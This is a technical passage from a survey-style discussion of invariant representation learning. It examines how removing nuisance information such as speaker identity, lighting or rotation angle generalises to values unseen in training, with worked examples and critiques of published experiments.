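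A model can also fail on familiar nuisance values if their relationship with the target changes. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on cows on grass and penguins near snow, then tested on a cow in the snow. The paper's guarantees assume that every background has some chance of appearing with every animal in the training distribution, so they don't cover a background that never appears there.

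### Speaker offsets in ten dimensions

An invented example shows how large the gap between seen and unseen speakers can be. Suppose an encoder outputs 50 numbers for each recording, and that for speaker $s$ this vector is

$$r = c + o_s.$$

The part $c$ varies between recordings but has the same distribution for every speaker. Each speaker $s$ has their own fixed offset $o_s$, and all the offsets lie in a 10-dimensional subspace.

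The developer has recordings of Anna, Ben and Carla. Three points lie in a plane, so the differences between the three offsets span two dimensions. If $P$ is the projection onto those two dimensions, replacing $r$ with $r - Pr$ makes the three offsets equal. The three speakers' representations then have the same distribution, so every probe, linear or not, has chance accuracy of 1/3.

Now Dora and Emil start using the system. Suppose each coordinate of an offset is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. The squared distance between their offsets is then spread evenly, on average, over the ten dimensions, and the encoder removes only two of them:

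$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|(I-P)(o_D-o_E)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|o_D-o_E\|^2} = \frac{10-2}{10} = 80\%.$$

Losing a fifth of the squared distance barely affects a probe. If $c$ is normally distributed and both it and the offsets have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the best possible probe can tell two typical new speakers apart with 98.7% accuracy before the removal and 97.7% after it. (A typical pair here is one whose squared distance equals the average.) Adding seen speakers closes the gap, since $k$ speakers reveal $k-1$ dimensions:

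| Seen speakers | Dimensions removed | Squared distance kept | Best accuracy on two new speakers (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 80% | 97.7% |
| 6 | 5 | 50% | 94.3% |
| 9 | 8 | 20% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 9 | 10% | 76.0% |
| 11 | 10 | 0% | 50.0% |

A probe on the seen speakers is at chance in every row, so its score cannot distinguish the first row from the last.

The number of speakers required depends on how many dimensions the nuisance acts through, not on how many people might use the system. If all offsets lay in one plane, Anna, Ben and Carla would be enough to remove everyone's, provided their three offsets did not fall on a line. But a nuisance described by one number can act through more than one dimension. For example, rotating an image changes only its angle, but moves its pixel values along a curve that bends through many dimensions.

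Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, carried out a similar removal on real speech. One of their encoders, CPC-big, produces a vector of 512 numbers for each short frame of audio. They averaged each speaker's vectors, found the main directions in which these averages differed, and projected those directions out. They then tested how well a linear probe could identify 40 speakers from single frames, where chance is about 2.5%. The probe's accuracy was 99.6% on the original vectors, 17.7% after they removed directions learned from the same 40 people, and 34.5% after they removed directions learned from 251 other people instead.

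The second removal took out more directions than the first (57 against 40), so the number of directions does not explain why it worked less well. Removing still more directions estimated from the 251 speakers increased the probe's errors only slowly. So most of the speaker information in this encoder lies in directions that can be found from a few hundred voices, but a substantial part does not. The removal also did little harm to the information about words, because speaker and speech-sound information lay in nearly perpendicular directions. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) found the two kinds of information in nearly perpendicular directions in all six trained models it examined.

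### How many seen values a method needs

Research on invariant risk minimization (IRM) gives the same count as the table, one more seen value than there are nuisance dimensions. IRM's goal is a representation on which the same predictor is optimal for every nuisance value, which is different from making the value unreadable. Researchers in this area call each nuisance value, such as one hospital, an environment or a domain.

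Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed data with two classes and two sets of features. One set relates to the class in the same way in every environment. The other set has $d$ dimensions, and its relation to the class changes between environments. If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features and the encoder is linear, IRM discards the changing features when there are more than $d$ environments. With $d$ or fewer, it relies on them, even with unlimited data from each environment. A predictor that uses only the changing features can then have a lower training loss than the one that ignores them.

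Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, worked with the same data model. Their first method compares the average input of one class across environments and projects out the differences, much as the encoder did with the speaker offsets. It also needs $d+1$ environments. Their second method compares covariances and can manage with two. Within a class, the environments share the covariance due to the stable features, so it cancels when one covariance is subtracted from the other:

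$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top.$$

The columns of $B$ are the directions through which the changing features enter the input, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of those features in the two environments. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ differ, two environments are enough to identify all $d$ directions. This would not help with Anna, Ben and Carla, because a fixed offset moves a speaker's vectors without changing how they vary. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) uses a more general model, with a random covariance in each environment, and aims for a number of environments that grows only logarithmically.

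Experimental results are mixed on how much these counts matter. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced IRM, proved a guarantee that needs a number of environments proportional to the number of parameters in the representation matrix, but reported that two environments were often enough in practice. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) kept the number of environments at three while adding nuisance dimensions, and on some of its test problems, every algorithm got worse.

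For nonlinear encoders, no simple count of training environments is enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can almost minimise the IRM objective and behave almost exactly like the ideal predictor on the training environments, yet give the same answers as an ordinary model on nearly all inputs from an environment far from the training ones. If the changing features have the opposite relation to the class in that environment, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. Ruling this out requires training environments that roughly cover the space of possible environments. In the speaker example, such an encoder would subtract the offset from any vector close to Anna's, Ben's or Carla's recordings and leave all other vectors unchanged. The theorem shows that such solutions exist, but not that training usually finds them.

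### Four tests on unseen values

The existing probe cannot test whether the encoder hides the new speakers, Dora and Emil, because it can only predict Anna, Ben or Carla. It would score 0% on their recordings whether the encoder hid their identities perfectly or revealed them completely. Mixing a few new speakers into the test set would therefore lower the probe's average accuracy and make the encoder look more invariant than it is.

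A tester can instead train a new probe on the unseen speakers. The tester runs their recordings through the frozen encoder and splits each speaker's recordings between the training and test sets. The test is closed-set for the probe, though the speakers are still new to the encoder. With $m$ equally common speakers, chance accuracy is $1/m$. Liu and colleagues tested their removal this way. The method needs enough recordings of each person to train on, and it compares the new speakers only with one another. If Dora and Emil used the same unfamiliar microphone, the encoder might move all their vectors to the same new place, and the probe would still score at chance.

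If there are only a few recordings of each person, a same-or-different test is more practical. It takes two vectors and scores their similarity, for example by the cosine of the angle between them. If the score reaches a threshold, the tester answers "same speaker". The false rejection rate is the share of same-speaker pairs that fall below the threshold, and the false acceptance rate is the share of different-speaker pairs that reach it. Suppose ten pairs have these scores:

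| Pairs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Same speaker | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Different speakers | 0.65, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.45, the test rejects one of the five same-speaker pairs (20%) and accepts two of the five different-speaker pairs (40%). At 0.75, it rejects 60% of the same-speaker pairs and accepts none of the different-speaker pairs. At 0.60, the false rejection and false acceptance rates are both 20%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%.

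If the representation is independent of the speaker, same-speaker and different-speaker pairs have the same distribution of scores. A threshold that accepts a share $a$ of different-speaker pairs then also accepts a share $a$ of same-speaker pairs and rejects the other $1-a$. The false acceptance rate $a$ equals the false rejection rate $1-a$ at 50%, so chance is an equal error rate (EER) of 50%, and a lower EER means more leakage.

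The pairs should be balanced for the words spoken, because two recordings of the same sentence may be similar whoever reads it. A fixed score such as the cosine can also miss a difference in directions where the vectors vary little. A trained score may detect that difference, but only if its training data include speakers who can be told apart by their vectors. The encoder has made the vectors for Anna, Ben and Carla identical, so the score can't be trained on them. A tester needs one group of unseen speakers to train the score and another to test it.

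The microphone problem calls for a classifier that separates seen speakers from unseen ones. It is tested on new recordings of both groups in equal numbers, so chance accuracy is 50%. The classifier can miss differences within the unseen group. If Dora's vectors fill one half of the region that the seen speakers occupy and Emil's fill the other half, the two together may be indistinguishable from the seen speakers, even though Dora's vectors are easy to tell from Emil's.

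Finally, the tester can compare how accurately the recogniser identifies words spoken by unseen people with its accuracy on new recordings of seen people. This comparison measures the practical consequence of leakage rather than invariance, so it has no chance level for leakage. Accuracy may stay high when the speaker's identity can be read from the representation but the predictor ignores it, and it may fall because the new people speak less clearly.

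The four invented encoders below are all perfectly invariant for Anna, Ben and Carla.

| What happens to Dora and Emil | New probe | Same or different | Seen or unseen | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps a separate offset | above chance | EER below 50% | above chance | may fall |
| Both get the same new offset | chance | EER 50% | above chance | may fall |
| Each fills half of the seen speakers' region | above chance | EER below 50% | chance | may fall |
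| Both fill the whole region, but with "yes" and "no" swapped | chance | EER 50% | chance | close to zero |

If the best possible new probe performs at chance, all the unseen speakers share one distribution. A seen-or-unseen classifier complements this test, because if the best possible one also performs at chance, that distribution is the same as the seen speakers'.

The result still applies only to the new values tested. For a claim about hospitals in general, the sample size is the number of hospitals, however many scans each provides. If ten randomly chosen hospitals all show no leakage, then with 95% confidence at most 26% of hospitals would show it. If only one hospital is tested and it shows no leakage, the limit is 95%.

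### Domains that are invariant only in training

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, measured invariance on seen and unseen values separately. They wanted to explain why methods designed to work on new domains rarely beat ordinary training on realistic data. Let $A_{\text{seen}}$ be the best accuracy with which a probe can name the domain of a vector from $n$ training domains. Let $A_{\text{all}}$ be the same after adding $m$ unseen domains, and $A_{\text{all}}^{(y)}$ the same using only samples of class $y$, of which there are $C$. The three measures are

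$$d_0' = A_{\text{seen}} - \frac{1}{n}, \qquad d_1' = A_{\text{all}} - \frac{1}{n+m}, \qquad d_2' = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{y} A_{\text{all}}^{(y)} - \frac{1}{n+m}.$$

Each measure is zero when the probe performs at chance. The first is the ordinary probe test, the second extends it to unseen domains, and the third tests conditional invariance. The probe belongs to the same family as the model's predictor, which was linear in the experiments. Galstyan and colleagues chose this so that the probe would ignore information the predictor could not use. A value near zero therefore does not rule out nonlinear leakage.

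The first two measures are hard to compare when they cover different numbers of domains, because the highest possible value is 0.67 for three domains and 0.75 for four. The researchers therefore replaced one training domain with an unseen one, keeping the total at three. If the two remaining training domains were identical and the unseen one perfectly recognisable, the best probe would be right two times in three. $d_1'$ would then be 0.33, only half the highest possible value, even though invariance had failed completely on the new domain.

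They also split the error on an unseen domain into four parts. The first is the model's error on its training domains. The second is the additional error from fitting a new linear classifier to the unseen domain alone, which is large if the representation does not separate the classes there. The third is the further increase from using one classifier for all domains, and the fourth is the increase from using the model's actual predictor.

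One data set was a version of Colored MNIST with five domains of handwritten digits, three for training, one for validation and one for testing. Within each domain, every image of the same digit had the same randomly chosen "colour", a vector of 50 numbers, and the colours changed between domains. All the methods, including ordinary training without a leakage penalty, produced representations that were invariant across the training domains. But the validation domain remained easy to distinguish from them, and the error there was usually above 80%. A linear classifier fitted to that domain alone could still separate the digits, so most of the error came from representing the same digit differently in different domains. Across saved models, the error correlated with $d_1'$ at 0.4 to 0.5. Larger networks fitted the training domains better but were less invariant on the new one.

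The exception was a penalty based on HSIC, the measure of dependence that Obliviator also uses. At a suitable strength, it made all the domains indistinguishable, and the test error fell to 9%, the same as in training. A stronger penalty made the representations collapse. Invariance on training domains can therefore extend to new ones, but $d_0'$ was low for every method here, so it could not be used to tell which one had succeeded.

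The other data set, Camelyon17, contains 450,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the target is whether an image shows a tumour. $d_0'$ and $d_1'$ were almost equal for every method, so invariance carried over to the new hospital about as well as it held in training. The models were still not accurate, and their error was unrelated to $d_1'$. In the better models, most of the error arose because the representation mixed up tumour and normal tissue from the new hospital. This part of the error also became more erratic as training made the hospitals harder to distinguish.

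Galstyan and colleagues then froze a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained only a linear classifier on its output. Probes could easily distinguish the hospitals, yet the error on the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. A model can therefore work on a new hospital without invariance. The two networks also differed in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison does not show that invariance caused the higher error, and the researchers say the causal link is unclear. The experiments had only two unseen hospitals, one for validation and one for testing.

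Later support for the Camelyon17 pattern is theoretical and does not repeat these measurements. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that forcing domains to match can discard information about the target, which raises both the training error and an upper bound on the error in a new domain. A higher bound does not necessarily mean a higher error. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) points out that the correct rule for predicting the target may itself differ between domains, which is a separate obstacle.

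Galstyan and colleagues prove that if a representation is conditionally invariant across all seen and unseen domains, meaning that $p(r \mid y)$ is the same in each, then a predictor that makes no errors in training makes none on the unseen domains either. Conditional invariance across the training domains alone guarantees much less. In an example from *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020), an input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the representation keeps only $x_1$. Within each class, $x_1$ has the same distribution in both training domains, and the rule "positive if $x_1$ is at least 1.5" is always right. In a new domain, $x_1$ is spread evenly from 0 to 2 for the positive class and from −2 to 0 for the negative class. The rule is now right for only a quarter of the positives, and its accuracy falls to 62.5%. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ would have allowed perfect accuracy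 in all three domains, even though it is not conditionally invariant.

### When invariance should carry over

In *Representation via Representations*, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020) give conditions under which adversarial training should work on new domains. They assume that the training domains are drawn at random, with possible repeats, from a fixed, finite family. As the number of draws grows, every domain in the family eventually appears many times. They prove that the best adversary's success then depends only on how far the encoder separates these domains, and is lowest when the encoder gives them all the same distribution.

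This result covers new domains only because every domain is eventually seen as more are drawn. With 20 equally likely hospitals, an average of about 17 remain unseen after three draws, and about one after 60.

A second theorem allows for domains that never appeared, provided each is close to a common one. Closeness here means $\mathcal H$-divergence, the largest difference in how often any classifier from a given class answers "yes" in the two domains. Suppose every domain lies within $\delta$ of one that has a probability of at least $p$. With enough data, the error on any domain is then, with high probability, at most about

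$$\frac{2}{p}\,\hat\beta + \delta,$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the average training error. The factor $2/p$ allows for the possibility that most of the training error falls on the one common domain that resembles the new one. If $p$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the training error is 1%, the limit is 25%. With a training error of 5% it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

The bound applies to every encoder and predictor in the class, whether or not the encoder is invariant, so it gives no reason to prefer adversarial training. The bound is also on prediction error, not leakage.

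In experiments by Deng and colleagues, training on more domains improved accuracy in an unseen domain. Accuracy rose from 86.1% with three training domains to 97.7% with six on their own version of Colored MNIST, and from 90.6% with four to 95.6% with ten on one set of synthetic data. But a random forest with no adversary improved even more on the same synthetic data, from 79.4% to 89.0%, and ten domains also supplied two and a half times as many training samples as four. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that invariance extended to the new domain.

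Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) do not require invariance in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*. They note that the earlier guarantee for unseen domains holds only if the observed domains cover the possible ones in $\mathcal H$-divergence. They instead assume that some classifier has an acceptable error in every domain, and they choose the classifier whose highest error across the training domains is lowest. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it would select a classifier that is perfect in half the domains and wrong 50% of the time in the rest over one that is wrong 30% of the time everywhere.

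With $n$ training domains, the share of new domains in which the chosen classifier exceeds the acceptable error is, with probability $1-\eta$, at most of the order of

$$\frac{D\log^2 n + \log(1/\eta)}{n}.$$

The constant $D$, which the paper calls the domain shattering dimension, measures how many domains the available classifiers can divide arbitrarily into ones where they do well and ones where they do badly. If all the domains are sufficiently similar, $D$ is 1 and fewer training domains are needed. The guarantee requires the new domains to come from the same distribution as the training domains, so it no longer applies if hospitals switch to a new kind of scanner after the researchers have collected their data.

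## Image experiments with unseen angles and distortions

Jaiswal and colleagues expected that an encoder that discards an attribute would handle values of that attribute missing from its training data. Their clearest test used digits rotated further than any in the training set. They also used photographs of faces and pictures of chairs, but in those tests the probe had to predict the same broad groups that appeared in training.

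### The two main methods

Controllable Adversarial Invariance (CAI), the adversarial method of Xie and colleagues, needs a nuisance label for every training example. In its original form, the encoder also receives this label, so that it can, for example, brighten a picture labelled as dark. An angle missing from training has no such label. Jaiswal and colleagues therefore left the autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues, which also needs this label, out of their tests at unseen angles, yet they report results for CAI. The encoder in their version of CAI probably received no label, because Jaiswal, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting*, treat CAI as the same model as Ganin and colleagues' gradient-reversal network, whose encoder receives none.

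Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance (UAI) is the split representation described earlier, which needs no nuisance labels. Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance*, introduced it. If $r$ is the part that goes to the predictor and $u$ is the other part, training minimises

$$100\,L_y(r) + 0.1\,L_x(\tilde r, u) + L_{\text{dis}}(r,u),$$

where $L_y$ is the predictor's error, $L_x$ is the decoder's error, and $\tilde r$ is a copy of $r$ with random entries set to zero. Without this noise, the decoder could take everything it needed from $r$, and $u$ could stay empty. The last term comes from the two adversaries. Without it, both parts could contain the angle.

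### Faces under five groups of lighting

The earlier lighting examples used Extended Yale B, a set of photographs of 38 people. In *Learning unbiased features* (2014), Li, Swersky and Zemel sorted its lighting directions into five groups: front, upper left, upper right, lower left and lower right. They trained on one photograph per person from each group, 190 in total, and used the rest to test how well a network identified the person. Later papers adopted this design.

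| Encoder | Lighting probe | Accuracy on identity |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| CAI | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| UAI without its adversaries | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| UAI | 0.24 | 0.95 |

CAI hardly differs from the untreated encoder on either measure. However, its scores match those Xie and colleagues published, while the other rows come from Jaiswal and colleagues' own experiments, so the probes may differ. The choice of probe matters because Louizos and colleagues' two probes differed by 13 points on a single representation of these faces. UAI removed far more, and most of the reduction came from the competition between predictor and decoder, since the probe's accuracy had already fallen to 0.28 without the adversaries.

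In 2018, Jaiswal and colleagues described the score of 0.24 as complete removal of the lighting information. In 2019, they called the same score nearly complete removal. Both times they took chance to be 0.20, but neither they nor Xie and colleagues report how common each lighting group is in the test set. The training set is balanced by design, but the test set is whatever images were left over. If the largest group made up 30% of the test set, a probe that had learned these shares could score 0.30 by always guessing that group, so 0.24 would be below chance. If the probe had learned from balanced data instead, random guesses spread evenly over the five groups would average 0.20 whatever the shares in the test set.

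Even if chance was 0.20, some leakage probably remained. The score of 0.24 is 3.3 standard errors above 0.20 on the 1,096 test images that Xie and colleagues used, assuming the images are independent.

The identity scores are also hard to compare across papers. Li and colleagues tested on about 2,000 images, nearly twice as many as Xie and colleagues, although both cite the same split. *Bayesian representation learning with oracle constraints* (2015) used a version of the data set with 2,414 images. Li and colleagues had no validation set and reported the best result on the test set. With no attempt to remove lighting, their network identified 72% of the faces and Jaiswal and colleagues' identified 90%. This 18-point difference is larger than the gain from any removal method.

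All five groups appear in training, so these scores are for seen values. Grouping also loses detail. Lopez, Regier and colleagues (2018), in *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, count 50 lighting conditions in the data set, or about ten per group, so a representation could remove the group and still encode the light's direction within it. They avoided this by using HSIC, the dependence measure in Obliviator, to penalise dependence on the direction itself. *DISCO* (2025), a newer bias-reduction method, also treats the light's horizontal and vertical angles as continuous variables, with the pose of the face as the target.

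### Digits at unseen angles

For the rotation experiment, Jaiswal and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten-digit images, and rotated the training images to −45°, −22.5°, 0°, 22.5° and 45°. CAI received the angle as a label with five possible values, and UAI received only the digit. The encoder and predictor had two layers each. After training, the researchers ran a probe for the five angles and measured digit accuracy at those angles and at ±55° and ±65°, which no model had seen.

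| Encoder | Angle probe (chance 0.20) | Digits, training angles | Digits, ±55° | Digits, ±65° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.586 | 0.974 | 0.826 | 0.674 |
| CAI | 0.384 | 0.958 | 0.826 | 0.662 |
| UAI without its adversaries | 0.409 | 0.972 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| UAI | 0.338 | 0.977 | 0.856 | 0.696 |

CAI lowered the probe's accuracy by 20 points, but at the new angles it only matched the untreated encoder (±55°) or did slightly worse (±65°). It also did slightly worse on the training angles. The 2019 paper added two other methods that use angle labels: Li and colleagues' network, which penalises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and the conditional variational information bottleneck (CVIB), which limits an estimate of mutual information. Neither beat the untreated encoder by more than half a point at either new angle.

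UAI did beat it, by 3.0 points at ±55° and 2.2 points at ±65°. The 2018 paper gives no standard deviations, so these differences are harder to judge. In the 2020 paper, the three methods with repeated runs had standard deviations of at most 0.9 points over five runs at the new angles. If UAI varies about as much, a gain of 3 points is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

The gain is small compared with the accuracy every model lost at the new angles. From the training angles to ±55°, accuracy fell by 14.8 points for the untreated encoder and 12.1 points for UAI. From the training angles to ±65°, it fell by 30.0 and 28.1 points. If the representation of each digit had the same distribution at every angle, accuracy would not have fallen, so conditional invariance did not extend to the new angles for any of these encoders. We cannot tell from these drops whether the angle could be predicted from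 the representation at those angles, because an encoder could also lose accuracy by confusing digits in a way that reveals nothing about the angle.

A probe on the new images could have answered that question, but the paper reports probe accuracy only for the training angles. For ±55° it shows t-SNE plots, which arrange high-dimensional vectors on a page so that close neighbours stay close. Images of some digits form separate clusters for +55° and −55° in the untreated encoder's plot but not in UAI's, and the researchers take this as evidence of invariance.

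The plot is weak evidence, since t-SNE can hide a difference that a trained probe would find easily. It also includes only the two new angles, so it cannot show whether images at ±55° differ from those at the training angles. There is no plot for CAI. The researchers could have used images they already had to train one new probe to separate +55° from −55° and another to separate the new angles from the training angles.

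In the reviews published by NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (2018), one reviewer called almost all the tasks "toyish in nature" and asked for a comparison with a spatial transformer, a network component that learns to reposition or straighten its input. Another wanted statistics over repeated runs and a test on a large collection of natural photographs. MNIST digits are only 28 pixels wide and the networks had two or three layers, so these scores are of historical interest and are weak evidence of how a large pretrained encoder would handle an unfamiliar rotation.

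### Chairs between the training angles

The chairs data set has computer-generated images of 1,393 chair types, each seen from 31 horizontal angles and two heights. The target is the chair type. Jaiswal and colleagues put alternate horizontal angles in the training and test sets, so every test angle was new. But the probe predicted whether the chair faced front, left, right or back rather than its exact angle, and all four groups occur in training.

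The probe's accuracy was 0.70 for the untreated encoder, 0.69 for CAI and 0.34 for UAI. CAI had therefore removed almost none of the nuisance information, even for the four groups it had labels for. Accuracy on chair type was 0.67 for the untreated encoder, 0.68 for CAI and 0.74 for UAI. Chance for the probe is about 0.25 if the groups are of similar size. UAI's 0.34 is still clear evidence of leakage, because the test set has more than 40,000 images.

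The chair test is also easier than the digit test. A new chair angle usually has a training angle close by on either side, so the encoder only has to interpolate, whereas digits at ±55° lie outside the training range. The probe predicts only broad groups of angles, so a representation could encode a chair's exact angle within the "front" group without raising the probe's score.

### Eroded, dilated and generated images

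Jaiswal and colleagues also took the encoders trained on rotated digits and tested them on digits with an unlabelled distortion. Dilation thickens a digit's strokes and erosion thins them, and a larger kernel strengthens the effect. The table gives digit accuracy for each kernel size.

| Encoder | Erosion, size 2 | Dilation, size 2 | Dilation, size 3 | Dilation, size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.872 | 0.942 | 0.847 | 0.534 |
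| CAI | 0.816 | 0.933 | 0.795 | 0.519 |
| UAI | 0.880 | 0.958 | 0.874 | 0.606 |

CAI did worse than the untreated encoder in every column. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that training with labels for one nuisance attribute can make a model worse at handling others. The 2019 paper's other results support this only in part. Li and colleagues' MMD network, which also used the angle labels, beat the untreated encoder at all three dilation sizes and was only 0.2 points behind on eroded digits. At the largest dilation, all of the four methods trained with labels except CAI did better than the untreated encoder.

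UAI did best in every column, which fits the idea that a method trained without nuisance labels can discard attributes nobody specified. MNIST digits already vary in thickness, so UAI had some chance to learn that thickness is irrelevant. But no probe tested whether thickness could still be predicted from its representation, and its accuracy fell to 0.606 at the largest dilation.

The researchers also compared removal directly with data augmentation. They used generative adversarial networks, which turn random vectors into synthetic images, to add unusual examples to the data sets Fashion-MNIST (ten kinds of clothing) and Omniglot (1,623 handwritten characters). They tested the models on more extreme images, made from random vectors further from the average than those used for training.

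| Training | Fashion-MNIST, extreme images | Omniglot, extreme images |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated, real images only | 0.640 | 0.414 |
| Untreated, with generated images | 0.876 | 0.535 |
| Split representation, with generated images | 0.889 | 0.558 |

Adding the generated images raised accuracy by 23.6 points on the clothing and 12.1 points on the characters. Also splitting the representation added 1.3 and 2.3 points. Augmentation, which the researchers call inclusion, therefore helped far more here than splitting, which they call exclusion. However, the extreme test images came from the same generators as the added training images, which favours augmentation. The variations had no names or labels, so a probe could not test for them.

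### Adversarial forgetting

The 2020 paper by Jaiswal, Moyer and colleagues claims to have reached chance exactly. Its encoder first computes a vector $h$ that must contain enough information for a decoder to rebuild the image. A second network, the forget gate, looks at the same image and computes a mask $m$ with entries between 0 and 1. The representation is the product of the two, entry by entry:

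$$r = h \odot m.$$

During training, an adversary learns to predict the nuisance attribute from $r$, but only the forget gate is trained against it. The encoder can therefore keep the angle in $h$, and the gate must mask it out. The penalty $\sum_i m_i(1-m_i)$ pushes each mask entry towards 0 or 1.

An entry of exactly 0 erases the corresponding part of $h$, but a small entry only shrinks it. For a fixed mask and added noise of variance $\sigma^2$, a bound derived in the paper limits the information that passes through each entry to

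$$I(r_i;h_i) \le \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{m_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h_i)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

bits. If $h_i$ has a variance of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, a mask entry of 0.001 lets through at most 0.007 bits. However, the trained model adds no noise. The researchers argue that rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic are enough. This is doubtful, because floating-point rounding errors shrink along with the numbers, so multiplying by 0.001 loses almost nothing. A probe that rescales its inputs could undo the shrinking, as in the earlier example of a speaker's identity in a coordinate of ±0.001.

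The probe was a two-layer network trained after the encoder. Over five runs, its average accuracy was 0.20 for lighting, 0.25 for the direction of the chairs and 0.201 for the angle of the digits. If each run used MNIST's standard 10,000 test images, the 90% interval for the digits is about 0.194 to 0.208, so this probe could recover at most a trace of the angle. The lighting result is less certain because the shares of the five groups are unknown.

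Other probe scores in the paper differ from those in the 2019 paper without explanation. For rotated digits, the probe's accuracy fell from 0.531 in 2019 to 0.380 in 2020 on Li and colleagues' MMD network, and from 0.428 to 0.382 on CVIB. The tasks were the same and each method's digit accuracies were identical to three decimal places, so a change in the probe or its training is a plausible cause. The shift for the MMD network is larger than the gap between UAI (0.338) and adversarial forgetting (0.201), so small differences in these scores are weak grounds for ranking methods.

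For the unseen angles, Jaiswal and colleagues again reported only digit accuracy. Their model scored 0.863 at ±55° and 0.730 at ±65°, which is 0.7 and 3.4 points higher than UAI. On the training angles, it scored 0.991 and made 61% fewer errors than UAI, but it made only 5% fewer at ±55° and 11% fewer at ±65°. Its accuracy fell by 12.8 points between the training angles and ±55°, slightly more than UAI's 12.1, even though the probe could no longer predict the training angles.

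## Speech and brain-signal experiments with unseen people

The rotated-digit experiments measured how well networks recognised digits at new angles, but nobody ran a probe on the new angles. Speech researchers have run that kind of test, because telling unfamiliar voices apart, or speaker verification, is a standard task in their field. They score it by the equal error rate (EER), for which chance is 50%.

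### A recogniser trained to hide 251 speakers

In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) wanted a phone to send a server only the encoder's output, which should be enough to transcribe the speech but not to identify the speaker.

They first trained a speech recogniser on about 960 hours of LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings. They then trained an adversary to identify the 251 speakers in a 100-hour part of that collection, so that the adversary would be strong before joint training began. Next, they trained the recogniser and adversary together with gradient reversal for 15 more passes through the 100 hours, with an adversary weight $\alpha$ of 0, 0.5 or 2. Finally, they froze the encoder, trained the adversary for another five passes and measured its accuracy on two held-out recordings of each speaker.

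The test on new people used 29 speakers whose recordings were not used in training. An attacker compared one minute of speech from a known person with another recording to determine whether both came from the same person. The attacker combined a network that turns each recording into a vector (an x-vector) with a statistical model that scores pairs of vectors. Srivastava and colleagues trained the attacker on the encoder's output for noisy copies of the 960-hour set.

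| Input to the attacker | Accuracy on 251 seen speakers (chance 0.4%) | EER on 29 new speakers (chance 50%) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio features, no encoder | 93.1% | 5.72% | – |
| Encoder, $\alpha = 0$ | 46.3% | 23.07% | 10.9% |
| Encoder, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 6.4% | 21.97% | 12.5% |
| Encoder, $\alpha = 2$ | 2.5% | 19.56% | 12.5% |

As the seen speakers became much harder to identify, the new ones became slightly easier to tell apart. The EER fell by 3.1 points for men and 4.0 points for women. Part of this fall may be luck, because the comparisons involve only 29 people and the paper reports one encoder for each weight, without error bars. It is much clearer that the EER did not move towards 50%, as it would have if the adversary had hidden new speakers too.

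Most of the protection for new speakers came from training the encoder to recognise words, which raised the EER from 5.72% to 23.07% without any adversary. Adding the adversary increased word errors on people absent from training, so it did not make the recogniser more robust to new voices either.

Even the seen speakers were not completely hidden. The probe's 2.5% accuracy, about 12 of the 502 test recordings, is six times the chance level of 1/251. A probe guessing at random would get 12 or more right less than once in 500,000 attempts. The true leak may be larger, because the probe started from the adversary's weights instead of random ones. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments with tweets, new probes found attributes that the adversary had missed. Training the probe for five extra passes on a frozen encoder reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

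### The missing control

Srivastava and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may not generalise to unseen speakers, but their two tests differed in more than the speakers. The closed-set classifier had three recurrent layers and was trained on 97 hours of speech from 251 people. The verification attacker had a different architecture and was trained on about 1,400 hours of augmented speech from more than 2,000 people. This attacker might also have recognised the 251 seen speakers. If so, the encoder had only learned to defeat one classifier and had no invariance that could generalise to unseen speakers.

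The researchers could have separated the two explanations by running the verification attacker on pairs of held-out recordings from the 251 speakers, but the paper reports no such test. An EER of around 20% would mean that the seen speakers were as exposed as the new ones and that the choice of attacker explains the contrast. An EER near 50% would mean that invariance held for the seen speakers but failed for the rest. For a fair comparison, they would have to retrain the attacker without the 251 speakers, because its original training data included them.

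The reverse test, training a classifier like the adversary on some recordings of the new speakers and testing it on others, would also help. If it identified them easily, that would show that the weaker classifier can succeed on new speakers even though it failed on those seen in training.

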